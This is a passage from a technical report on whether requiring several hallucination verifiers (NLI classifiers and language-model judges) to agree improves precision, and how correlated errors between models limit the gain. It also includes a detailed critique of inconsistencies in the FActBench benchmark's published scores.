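| 4 | 66 | 99.7 | 15 | 98.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 59 | 99.9 | 46 | 99.6 | 12 |

The loss triples with each verifier. If r is the recall of each verifier, f its false-accept rate, and S and U the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the loss from adding one verifier to a panel of n is

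(S ÷ U) × (r ÷ f)ⁿ × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f).

The middle factor grows because each verifier leaves fewer unsupported claims for the next one to catch, while the number of supported claims shrinks much more slowly. At a base rate of 80%, the fifth verifier rejects about 52 supported claims and stops roughly one unsupported claim. Averaging over the whole panel makes the tradeoff look much better, because going from one verifier to five rejects 248 more supported claims and stops about 60 more unsupported ones, or only 4.2 supported claims rejected per error stopped.

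A long chain can keep most good cases if each member almost never rejects one. Viola and Jones calculate that ten classifiers which each keep 99% of faces and 30% of everything else will keep about 90% of faces and only six in a million of the rest. By the same calculation, ten verifiers with 90% recall would keep 35% of supported claims. Viola and Jones don't need to assume independence, because they measure each classifier's rates on the cases that actually reach it, and rates measured that way always multiply exactly. They also trained each classifier on the mistakes of the earlier ones and lowered its threshold until it found enough faces. An operator who combines ready-made verifiers has done neither, and should at least measure the second verifier on claims the first has passed.

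### Serial and parallel testing

Doctors used this arithmetic long before hallucination filters existed. *Evaluation of Screening for Disease* (1961), which summarises a monograph by Robert Thorner and Quentin Remein of the US Public Health Service, describes two ways to combine screening tests. In series, a person counts as positive only if every test is positive, which is the unanimity rule if "positive" means "supported". In parallel, one positive test is enough. Series testing raises specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) and lowers sensitivity (the medical name for recall), and parallel testing does the opposite. In that text, "precision" means that a test gives consistent results when repeated, which differs from its meaning in this report.

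The meanings of "series" and "parallel" have also shifted. Böttcher and colleagues use them for the timing of the tests and name the rule for combining results separately. In their terms, a nationwide Slovenian study of Covid-19 antibodies is "parallel", although it counted people as positive only if both tests were positive. In the example of 1,000 claims, running the verifiers one after the other would take 1,780 checks instead of 2,000. The reduction is small because the first verifier passes most claims on to the second.

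Fanshawe and colleagues give real counts for a repeated test. Of 1,309 patients who twice took a stool test for bowel cancer, 10 had cancer:

| | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer | Precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 9 | 129 | 6.5 |
| Both tests positive | 8 | 63 | 11.3 |

Requiring two positives stopped 66 false alarms but missed one more cancer, or about 0.015 extra missed cancers per false alarm stopped. That ratio is tiny but probably still unacceptable, because a missed cancer is so much worse than a false alarm. The recall estimate is also very rough, since there were only ten cancers. Precision nearly doubled, but it would have risen much more if the errors had been independent, because about 11 false alarms would have remained instead of 63.

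Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994), in *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, found a similar shortfall with two different thyroid tests. With 81 healthy people for each patient, the pair would have had a precision of 73.5% if the tests were independent, but the measured results gave 35.1%. Requiring agreement still more than doubled precision, since the paper's figures imply about 14% and 16% for the single tests.

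*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024) applied the medical terms to language models. The models decided which abstracts belonged in a systematic review, a study that collects all the research on a question. Pairs in series, where both models had to vote to include an abstract, had higher precision on average, and pairs in parallel had higher recall.

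Their results also show the subset argument in reverse. On a sample of 800 abstracts, GPT-3.5 with a prompt that leaned heavily towards inclusion found every eligible one, with a precision of 45.8%. Sanghera and colleagues report 66 parallel pairs with perfect recall, and the highest precision among them was also 45.8%. Ten of the pairs with that precision combined GPT-3.5 with another language model, so they did no better than GPT-3.5 alone. A partner in parallel can only add abstracts, and GPT-3.5 had already included all the eligible ones, so any abstract the partner added was a mistake.

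### Does consensus escape the trade-off?

In *MAVERICK*, Dong, Yao and Dong (2026) argue that lowering either error rate of a single verifier raises the other, but that consensus "transcends" this trade-off if the verifiers' errors are conditionally independent. Their system checks whether the references in a generated text are real. Three agents with different sources of evidence, thresholds and criteria examine each reference. The system releases an output automatically only if all three agree, and it sends ambiguous cases to a person. If each agent wrongly accepts a fabricated reference with probability p, then k independent agents all do so with probability pᵏ. In a test on 5,094 references, 93.4% received an unambiguous verdict and none of the 1,280 fabricated ones got through.

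If the agents' errors are not independent, only the subset argument still applies. The false-accept rate of the three agents together is then no higher than that of the agent with the lowest rate, and may be equal to it.

If the agents err independently, pᵏ is correct, but it covers only one of the two error rates. Recall shrinks by the same multiplication. If each agent accepts 97% of real references, three independent agents will all accept only 91%. MAVERICK sensibly sends the ambiguous cases, about 336 of the 5,094, to human reviewers, who save the good references but have to spend time doing so. A filter without reviewers would reject the disputed references and face the full trade-off.

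The test is also too small to confirm the formula. Dong and colleagues describe their result as consistent with p³ being at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one fabricated reference in 42,000. But zero errors in 1,280 trials is consistent with any rate up to about 0.23% (the usual 95% limit), roughly a hundred times higher. The result does give some evidence about overlap. A p³ of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a p of 2.9%, and if the agents had erred that often and always on the same references, about 37 fabrications would have got through. But if each agent's error rate was much lower than 2.9%, a single agent might have done nearly as well.

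Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, derive a similar guarantee for majority voting: the chance of choosing a hallucinated answer falls exponentially as the number of judges grows. They assume that judge calls made in fresh context windows are independent. Their experiments match the theory exactly, but they simulated the judges with a program that flipped the correct label at random 25% of the time, separately for each vote. The match therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real judges make independent errors.

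The MAVERICK claim holds up better if the operator also loosens the verifiers. Suppose each verifier in the 1,000-claim example now passes 95% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones. If their errors are independent, the pair passes 90.25% of supported claims and 16% of unsupported ones. Both figures are better than the original single verifier's 90% and 30%. This doesn't contradict the subset argument, because loosening the verifiers changed their verdicts.

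The improvement comes from the extra information that the second verifier brings, and a better single model could lower both error rates too. Viola and Jones compared a single face classifier that used 200 image features with a chain of ten classifiers that used 20 features each and all had to agree. The two were about equally accurate, but the chain ran almost ten times faster.

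## Independence: when verifiers make the same mistakes

In the example of 1,000 claims, adding a second verifier raised precision from 92.3% to 97.3%, assuming the two verifiers' errors were independent. The gain is smaller when verifiers make the same mistakes, and language models have shared many of them in tests.

### What conditional independence means

If A and B stand for each verifier passing a claim, conditional independence means that, among supported claims,

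P(A and B | supported) = P(A | supported) × P(B | supported),

and the same equation holds for unsupported claims. The condition matters because any two good verifiers usually agree, simply because both are usually right. The two independent verifiers in the example return the same verdict on 77% of the claims.

If an operator runs a verifier alongside an exact copy of itself, with random sampling off, both give the same verdict on every claim, including those they get wrong. Requiring them to agree therefore changes neither precision nor recall.

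Verifiers can make the same mistake even when their models are different. Suppose two excellent verifiers come from different companies and have nothing in common, but the retrieval program gives both the letter of another Mrs Lee, who smokes. Both read the letter correctly and pass the claim "She smokes", so the filter passes a claim that the right letter doesn't support. Independence therefore depends on the whole checking process, including the evidence, and an operator cannot establish it by looking at the models alone.

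### The thousand claims again

The usual measure of shared error is the correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 for independent verdicts and 1 for identical ones. If two verifiers pass shares a and b of some class of claims, the share that both pass is

ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept, and the algebra is the same for supported claims. If the verdicts in the example have a correlation of 0.4 within each class, both verifiers pass 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 84.6% of the supported claims (about 677) and 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 17.4% of the unsupported ones (about 35). Precision is then 95.1% and recall is 84.6%.

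| Correlation on supported claims | Correlation on unsupported claims | Right passes | Wrong passes | Precision, % | Recall, % | Loss per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 648 | 18 | 97.3 | 81.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 677 | 35 | 95.1 | 84.6 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 648 | 35 | 94.9 | 81.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 677 | 18 | 97.4 | 84.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 720 | 60 | 92.3 | 90.0 | no change |

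Equal correlation in both classes shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor, 1 − ρ. The second verifier now rejects 43 more supported claims instead of 72, and stops 25 more unsupported ones instead of 42. The factor cancels in the ratio, so the loss stays at 1.7 supported claims per unsupported claim stopped, though the cancellation is exact only if the two verifiers have the same rates. The second verifier takes just as much computing as before but has a smaller effect.

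The tradeoff gets worse when the verifiers' errors are correlated mainly on unsupported claims, with 2.9 supported claims lost for each false accept prevented. The best pair of verifiers would reject the same supported claims but accept different unsupported ones. If errors on supported claims are independent, adding the second verifier lowers precision only when the correlation on unsupported claims exceeds about 0.86.

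### Frequent disagreement, different companies

Two verifiers can disagree often and still share almost as many errors as their error rates allow. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 2,675 responses that other models had written from supplied documents. Two of the six had the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%, but opposite weaknesses. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, wrongly rejected 28.8% of the supported responses and wrongly passed 5.9% of the unsupported ones. Perplexity's Decider, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, wrongly rejected 3.2% and wrongly passed 31.5%.

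These rates and the published overlap imply that the two models disagreed on about 26% of the responses. Both were wrong on 4%. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 1.3%, and their error rates allow at most 4.2%. So the Decider also accepted nearly every unsupported response that GPT-6 Sol accepted, and GPT-6 Sol also rejected nearly every supported response that the Decider rejected. A filter that required both to agree would return almost the same verdicts as GPT-6 Sol alone.

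Two models' errors may be only moderately correlated even when one model makes every error the other makes. On the unsupported responses, where the error rates are 5.9% and 31.5%, the correlation coefficient cannot exceed about 0.37.

Choosing the second verifier from a different company helps, but not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors. It also finds that more accurate models share more errors, which suggests the problem won't disappear as models improve.

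Gorbett and colleagues measured how much pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They trained simple classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from the internal activations of 15 models from five families. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. That share also depends on how often each model errs, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. An operator who picks a less accurate model because it comes from another company may well end up with more shared errors.

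### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 text pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label. Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every two models, which averaged 0.391, and converted it into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey statistics:

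effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. The result is the number of independent voters whose average would be as stable as that of the k correlated ones. It equals k if the correlation is 0, and 1 if the judges are identical. Here it is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

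All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs, and their shared answer was right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other pairs.

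The three most correlated pairs of models all came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had 0.44. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine models were worth. Asking the models to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

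Effective votes describe averages and majorities, so the operator can't substitute 2.18 for the number of verifiers in the formulas for a unanimous filter. With the models' average error rate of 32.5%, that substitution would predict that all nine were wrong on about 86 pairs, when the actual number was 51.

The 9.1% error rate on unanimous pairs also includes errors other than false accepts. A filter passes only claims labelled "entailment", so confusing "neutral" with "contradiction" does no harm. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 21 were confusions of that kind and 23 were entailments that the panel labelled as something else. That leaves at most 7 unsupported claims that all nine models passed, out of 524 in the sample. On this evidence, the shared mistakes that matter to a filter are mostly wrong rejections. A panel of two would let more unsupported claims through than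 a panel of nine.

### How much of this is disputed labels?

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. If 45 annotators choose "neutral" and 40 choose "entailment", nine models that answer "entailment" are all marked wrong, even though 40 annotators gave the same answer.

The breakdown of the 51 pairs largely supports this objection. Thirty-six came from the third of the sample on which the annotators disagreed most, and only 5 from the third on which they disagreed least. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. In the least disputed third, all nine models were wrong on 1.5% of the pairs. The 90.9% figure therefore probably understates how far an operator can trust unanimous verdicts on clear claims.

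The judges' errors stay correlated even when the pairs are less ambiguous. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can choose the better of two responses and doesn't take its correct answers from a poll of annotators. Kohli also simulated independent judges who make more errors on disputed pairs. Grading the pairs into three levels of dispute accounted for 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy, and ten levels accounted for 13.5%. So although ambiguity explains much of the worst-looking number, it explains rather little of the lost independence.

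Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, went further and stopped relying on a single correct label for each item. They collected answers from 32 models on samples from Kohli's three datasets. When scored against one label per item, the 32 models were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, slightly fewer than the earlier nine models on each dataset. The extra judges clearly added very little, but because the panels differ, this doesn't prove that adding judges does harm.

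On the three datasets, the votes of the 32 models matched the full spread of the 100 annotators' answers about as closely as the answers of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would reach only the equivalent of 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

A second measure captures how varied the models' departures from the human answers are. On the first dataset, it rose from 2.8 people to 4.2 when Li and colleagues replaced the most common human label with the full spread of labels, so single labels exaggerate how similar the models' errors are. Even on this more generous measure, 32 models are equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people.

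In panels of five or seven models, Li and colleagues replaced at most two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This raised the second measure by 25% to 56% and slightly improved the accuracy of the majority vote. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

### Combining hallucination detectors

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, tested combinations of models on hallucination detection. Six language models examined 800 responses from real conversations, 251 of which human annotators had marked as hallucinated. The best single model had an F1 score of 63.9 out of 100 (F1 combines the precision and recall of the flags). Three majority votes among the models scored lower, at 62.7, 61.2 and 58.9. Ren and colleagues suggest that correlated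 errors limited the benefit of voting.

They may be right, but the result doesn't prove it. A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even if all errors are independent, because the weaker members' votes count equally. If three independent judges are right 75%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 72% of the time. The models also had no source document to check against, and they didn't have to agree unanimously.

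### Evidence in favour of agreement between models

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, found a benefit from mixing models. They put questions from 11 tests to 15 language models, many times each, and measured how much the answers varied, with low variation meaning that nearly all the answers agreed. They wanted to know whether near-unanimous agreement is a better sign of a correct answer when the answers come from several models rather than one. Both arrangements used the same number of answers, about 40 per question.

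A single model can give the same wrong answer 40 times, but a different model is less likely to repeat it. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, 92% separated right answers from wrong ones better than their best member did when asked repeatedly. The average improvement was 1.8% over the best member and 5.6% over the median member.

This is consistent with the finding of two effective votes because the studies used different baselines. Till and colleagues compared a mixed team with one model consulting itself, which is close to the case of a verifier and its exact copy, while Kohli compared a mixed panel with fully independent judges. Real panels fall between these baselines, and the small gain over the best member suggests that they are often nearer to the copy.

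The benefit may also be smaller for verifiers than for models that answer questions. Models that get a multiple-choice or mathematical question wrong can give different wrong answers, so agreement on an answer suggests that it is right. A filter counts only passes and rejections, so two verifiers that are both wrong about a claim always agree. Even with several options, models can often choose the same wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

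### Where shared errors come from

Retrieval errors affect every verifier that receives the retrieved text. When retrieval misses the sentence that supports a claim, as it did for about 6% of the claims in the tuning set of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, careful verifiers will all reject the claim. These shared rejections lower recall, but adding a second verifier doesn't increase this loss. Retrieving a document about the wrong patient, or an outdated edition of a guideline, is more dangerous because it can lead all the verifiers to pass the same unsupported claim.

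Faulty claim splitting has similar effects, because every verifier receives the same defective claims. For instance, if splitting a sentence removes the word "because", all the verifiers can pass both halves without checking the link between them.

Different models learn the same beliefs from their training data, which probably explains why two models from different companies both passed the INTEGROUND claim about summer sunlight. Small classifiers may pick up such errors indirectly if a language model writes or labels their training examples. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) mentions MiniCheck, a family of small fact-checkers that learned from synthetic data.

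Ambiguous wording can lead verifiers to make the same error as measured against the label, regardless of which interpretation is right. For example, according to a source document, Mrs Lee went into hospital on 3 May and left on 12 May. The claim "She spent ten days in hospital" is supported if both of those dates count as days, and unsupported if only nights count. If two verifiers count one way and the annotator counted the other way, both verifiers will be marked wrong.

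When some claims are harder to check than others, verifiers' errors are correlated even without a shared quirk. Suppose half of the unsupported claims are subtle and half are blatant, and each verifier passes 55% of the subtle ones and 5% of the blatant ones. The average is 30%, as in the example. If the errors are independent within each half, both verifiers pass 15.3% of the unsupported claims instead of 9%, a correlation of about 0.3. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had difficulty with the same kind of response. GPT-6 Sol missed 5% of the responses that contained an evident hallucination and 22% of those with only subtle ones. The Decider missed 29% and 58%.

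### Is an NLI classifier a more independent partner?

A small NLI classifier and a language model probably share fewer false accepts than two language models do, because they differ in world knowledge and in how much of the document they read at once. But a mixed pair is just as exposed to bad retrieval, faulty splitting and ambiguous claims.

Two verifiers with different weaknesses also reject different supported claims, and requiring agreement discards every claim that either one rejects. A mixed pair could therefore have better precision than two language models but worse recall.

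The closest direct evidence comes from decision models such as the Decider and its commercial rival Jev, which, like classifiers, return probabilities without text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared both with three language models that graded the same work against written criteria. In the cases where each decision model was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time and the Decider's 86.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50.3% and 47.9%. Some of this agreement may come from the labels, since most of the models also rated work more harshly than the human raters did. Li, Miao and colleagues also found that errors unique to Jev were rare, on tasks that included checking answers against evidence.

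So returning a probability instead of an argument doesn't by itself make a verifier independent. But these results may not apply to NLI classifiers. The Decider is a retrained version of Qwen, a general language model with 27 billion parameters, so it probably has more in common with a language-model judge than a small NLI classifier does.

Two verifiers' separate error rates don't show how many errors will get past both. In the INTEGROUND test on EntailmentBank, when the evidence was incomplete, the smaller NLI classifier passed 21% of the claims and GPT-4o passed 66%. If their errors were independent, 14% of the claims would get past both, but the two rates are compatible with any figure from 0% to 21%. A later section reports how often an NLI classifier and a language model disagreed in one test, but a disagreement rate isn't enough either. The Decider and GPT-6 Sol disagreed often, yet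 the one that made fewer errors shared nearly all of them with the other.

None of the studies of shared error above measures how often a small NLI classifier and a chain-of-thought judge make the same mistake on atomic claims, with supported and unsupported claims counted separately. An operator can measure this, but it takes many labelled claims. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrongly passed only 28 of the 198 unsupported claims counted in the first section. If a second verifier passed 12 of those 28, its false-accept rate on them would be 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 63%, which is too wide to tell a useful second verifier from a poor one.

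Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no labels. The operator gives both verifiers a claim and its opposite, such as "Her pneumonia lasted seven days" and "Her pneumonia did not last seven days". A consistent document can support at most one of them, so if both verifiers accept both statements, they share at least one false accept. The check misses cases where both accept only the unsupported statement. When they tested it on the models' own yes-or-no answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes, it revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

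## FActBench: unanimity used as a score

In the medical benchmark FActBench, Afzal and colleagues used "Unanimous Voting" to score how factual a text was, not to filter it. The score was the share of the text's atomic claims that both an NLI classifier and a language-model judge passed. On three of four tasks, it came close to the ratings of people with medical backgrounds, and Afzal and colleagues concluded that unanimous voting was the most reliable of their methods. This result is useful to anyone who needs a score, but it is weak evidence about which claims a filter would let through.

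### The texts and the two verifiers

Afzal and colleagues published the benchmark in August 2025. They tested six language models that are now old: GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model summarised 1,000 medical research articles and wrote plain-language ("lay") summaries of 1,000 others. It also answered 1,130 biomedical questions twice, once with expert-selected snippets that contain the evidence (the retrieval task) and once from memory (the open-ended task).

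The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, that its developer had trained on long inputs (1,280 tokens, or somewhat under a thousand words). The source articles were much longer, averaging 3,054 words for the ordinary summaries and 6,697 for the lay ones, and the paper doesn't explain how the classifier handled the excess text. The paper also describes the classifier's inputs the wrong way round, with the claim as the premise and the evidence as the hypothesis. The mistake is probably in the description and not in the code, because a one-line claim hardly ever entails a whole article, yet the classifier passed most claims from the summaries.

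The judge was GPT-4o mini running an adapted version of FActScore, a program that splits a text into atomic claims and checks each against Wikipedia. Afzal and colleagues call this chain-of-thought prompting. However, the prompt in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) ends with "True or False?" and doesn't ask for reasoning, so the judge may have written little or none.

Claims that failed the check against the source document went on to the Wikipedia check described earlier. For the classifier, however, the paper mentions sending on only the claims labelled as contradicted and doesn't specify what happened to the neutral ones.

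Eight employees with medical backgrounds then rated 80 of the texts, 20 per task, for factual correctness on a scale from 1 to 100. Two people rated each text, and they could consult both the source and Wikipedia. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

### How close the scores came

The average scores were as follows. The baseline is the original FActScore method, which checks claims against Wikipedia alone.

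| Task | Baseline | Judge | Classifier | Unanimity | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 54.81 | 96.87 | 85.41 | 83.45 | 84.0 |
| Lay summaries | 52.5 | 97.6 | 91.09 | 88.94 | 88.7 |
| Retrieval | 38.43 | 100.0 | 83.04 | 83.04 | 87.3 |
| Open-ended | 71.26 | 88.17 | 31.61 | 31.31 | 62.7 |

The unanimous-vote score is within about half a point of the human score on both kinds of summary. It is four points below the human score on the retrieval task and 31 points below on open-ended answers, where the baseline comes closest to the human score.

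The unanimous score depends mostly on the classifier. In the retrieval task, the judge passed every claim, so the unanimous score is the same as the classifier's. On the other tasks, the judge's veto lowered the classifier's score by 2.0, 2.2 and 0.3 points. On the summaries, given the two verifiers' separate pass rates, the unanimous score had to fall between 82.3 and 85.4, within two points of the human score of 84.0, however their verdicts overlapped.

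Afzal and colleagues write that unanimity "correlates best" with the experts, but they publish no correlation coefficient. The four averages in the table give a coefficient of 0.99 for unanimity, 0.99 for the classifier alone and 0.97 for the judge. Four points are very few, and the coefficients are high mainly because all three methods and the experts score open-ended answers lowest. Correlation also ignores the level of a score, so the judge reaches 0.97 even though its scores are 9 to 25 points too high on every task.

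The average distance from the human rating is a better guide. It is 9.1 points for unanimity, 9.8 for the classifier and 15.0 for the judge. It is unclear whether unanimity's small advantage over the classifier would hold in a larger sample. If a method typically missed the human rating of a single text by 15 points in either direction, its average miss over 20 texts would be uncertain by about three points.

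The humans were also measuring something slightly different from the share of supported claims. A reader who finds one dangerous error in a text of 20 claims might give it 60, even though 95% of the claims are supported.

### What the averages reveal about individual claims

Afzal and colleagues recommend unanimous voting where precision matters most, but they had no labels for individual claims and report neither precision nor recall. However, if the human ratings are roughly the share of supported claims, some limits follow from the averages.

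The paper's annotators rated about 62.7% of the claims in open-ended answers as supported, but unanimous voting passed only 31.31%. Even if every claim it passed was supported, recall was at most 50%. The judge alone passed 88.17%, so at most 71% of the claims it passed were supported. The paper concludes that language models are "mostly factually incorrect" when they answer medical questions from memory, but this conclusion relies on a score that probably missed at least half of the supported claims.

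The summaries are harder to interpret because the score is about right. If the rule rejected one supported claim in twenty, it passed 79.8 of every 84. To reach a score of 83.45, it must also have passed about 3.7 of the 16 unsupported claims, a false-accept rate of 23%. If it rejected one supported claim in ten, the false-accept rate must have been 49%. Either the rule made very few errors or its wrong passes offset its wrong rejections, and the averages don't show which.

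### A check on the published table

The main results of FActBench cover all the generated texts, with separate figures for each model and task. One half of the table uses only the source document as evidence, and the other adds Wikipedia. Simple arithmetic turns up a problem in the document-only half. A unanimity score cannot exceed the lower of the two separate scores, but in 16 of the 24 document-only entries it does, and in 14 of those it equals the mean of the two scores to within 0.1. Five examples:

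| Task and model | Judge | Classifier | Mean of the two | Published "unanimity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-4o mini | 95.8 | 77.4 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Lay summaries, Llama 3.1 70B | 96.1 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o mini | 25.4 | 77.7 | 51.55 | 51.5 |
| Retrieval, Mistral 7B | 82.9 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Open-ended, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 35.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

Averaging text by text doesn't explain this, because the conjunction cannot exceed either vote in any text. Someone probably entered the mean of the two votes instead of the conjunction. Of the two remaining entries, Mixtral's 95.5 for summaries is higher than both of its votes (95.2 and 87.86) and may be a misprint for 85.5, which would fit the neighbouring rows. Gemma's 43.7 on the retrieval task has no obvious explanation.

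The two halves of the table are also inconsistent with each other. A second source can only turn unsupported claims into supported ones, so adding Wikipedia should never lower a unanimity score, but it does in ten of the 24 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on open-ended answers, the score falls from 55.0 to 32.1.

This check covers only the published figures, so it cannot show what the program did. It does not undermine the comparison with humans, which uses the scores with Wikipedia included. Those 24 entries and the four averages above are all within the limits. However, the document-only unanimity figures are not reliable as results of the rule or as a basis for judging how much Wikipedia helped.

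A related oddity does affect the comparison with humans. For GPT-4o mini's answers in the retrieval task, the judge found 25.4% of the claims supported by the snippets, and the baseline found 19.4% supported by Wikipedia. Combining these two checks could have passed at most 44.8% of the claims, yet the judge's two-step score is 97.3%. Six of the judge's 24 two-step scores exceed the corresponding sum. Its Wikipedia step must therefore have been far more lenient than the baseline's. The two may have searched different articles, since Afzal and colleagues added a language model to choose the topic. The judge's perfect score on the retrieval sample more likely reflects this leniency than flawless answers.

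### A good score can come from a poor filter

A score needs only the right number of passes, but a filter needs the right claims to pass. If 84 of 100 claims are supported and a rule passes 83, the score is off by one point in each of these cases:

| Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Precision, % | Recall, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| 75 | 8 | 90.4 | 89.3 |
| 67 | 16 | 80.7 | 79.8 |

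In the last case, the rule lets through every unsupported claim. Picking 83 claims at random would do slightly better, with a precision of about 84%. The error in the score is the number of wrong passes minus the number of wrong rejections, so large numbers of both can cancel out.

Min and colleagues measured both things on the same texts, in one of the earlier uses of unanimity between different kinds of verifier. Human annotators had split model-written biographies into claims and labelled each against Wikipedia. One verifier was a language model that judged each claim using retrieved passages. The other estimated how likely each word of the claim was, given Wikipedia text, and passed the claim if the average was high enough. In the table below, "both" means that both verifiers had to support the claim. F1 measures how well the method identifies unsupported claims.

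| Method | ChatGPT biographies: error in score | F1 | PerplexityAI biographies: error in score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LLaMA judge | 17.1 | 61.9 | 0.1 | 51.1 |
| Small LLaMA judge, both | 0.4 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT judge | 6.8 | 80.2 | 0.8 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT judge, both | 4.7 | 77.8 | 8.7 | 60.8 |

The small judge with the second check scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7, almost the same as the humans' 58.3, but the ChatGPT judge on its own was much better at finding unsupported claims. Most of the ChatGPT judge's mistakes came from passing unsupported claims, which pushed its score up. The small pair made more mistakes, but in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out. On the biographies from PerplexityAI, a search-based system that made fewer errors, requiring agreement made the small judge's nearly exact score less accurate, even though its F1 rose slightly.

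Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, deliberately uses this cancellation. To measure how often language models recommend products, films or businesses that are not in a given catalogue, Ravikumar needed an automatic check of whether a title is there. Compared with 201 human labels, the chosen judge wrongly passed 8 items and wrongly rejected 16. These 24 errors affect about 12% of the items but shift the overall rate by only four points. Ravikumar chose the judge mainly for that small shift, which is sensible for measuring a rate, but warns that it doesn't make the individual verdicts reliable.

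Unanimity can improve a filter while making the score less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 80% are true. Requiring two independent verifiers to agree raises precision but lowers the score from 78% to 66.6%.

### Correcting a score when the error rates are known

A biased score is easier to correct than a bad filter. Epidemiologists had the same problem when using imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease was. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the raw share of positive results is a poor estimate of prevalence and gave a correction.

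Let b be the true share of supported claims, r the filter's recall and f its false-accept rate. The share of claims that pass is

p = r × b + f × (1 − b),

because the filter passes r of the supported claims and f of the rest. Solving for b gives

b = (p − f) ÷ (r − f).

For the two verifiers above, r is 81% and f is 9%. With 66.6% of claims passed, b = (0.666 − 0.09) ÷ (0.81 − 0.09) = 0.576 ÷ 0.72 = 0.80, which is the true share. Both rates must be those of the pair acting together, because multiplying the verifiers' separate rates would assume independence again.

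Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They find that the raw score is too high when b is below f ÷ (f + 1 − r) and too low when b is above it. This crossover is at 75% for the single verifier, which has a recall of 90% and a false-accept rate of 30%, and at 32% for the independent pair. A unanimity score will therefore usually understate how factual a text is, unless the text is very inaccurate or the verifiers share many false accepts.

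The correction needs many human labels. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 100 labelled claims of each class would give an estimate of b in the example only to within about nine points either way, even if the filter had checked an unlimited number of other claims. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of recall. Labelling about 170 supported claims and 30 unsupported ones instead would narrow the margin to seven points, and Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to find a good split. The single verifier's raw score was only two points off, so a correction based on 200 labels could easily make it less accurate.

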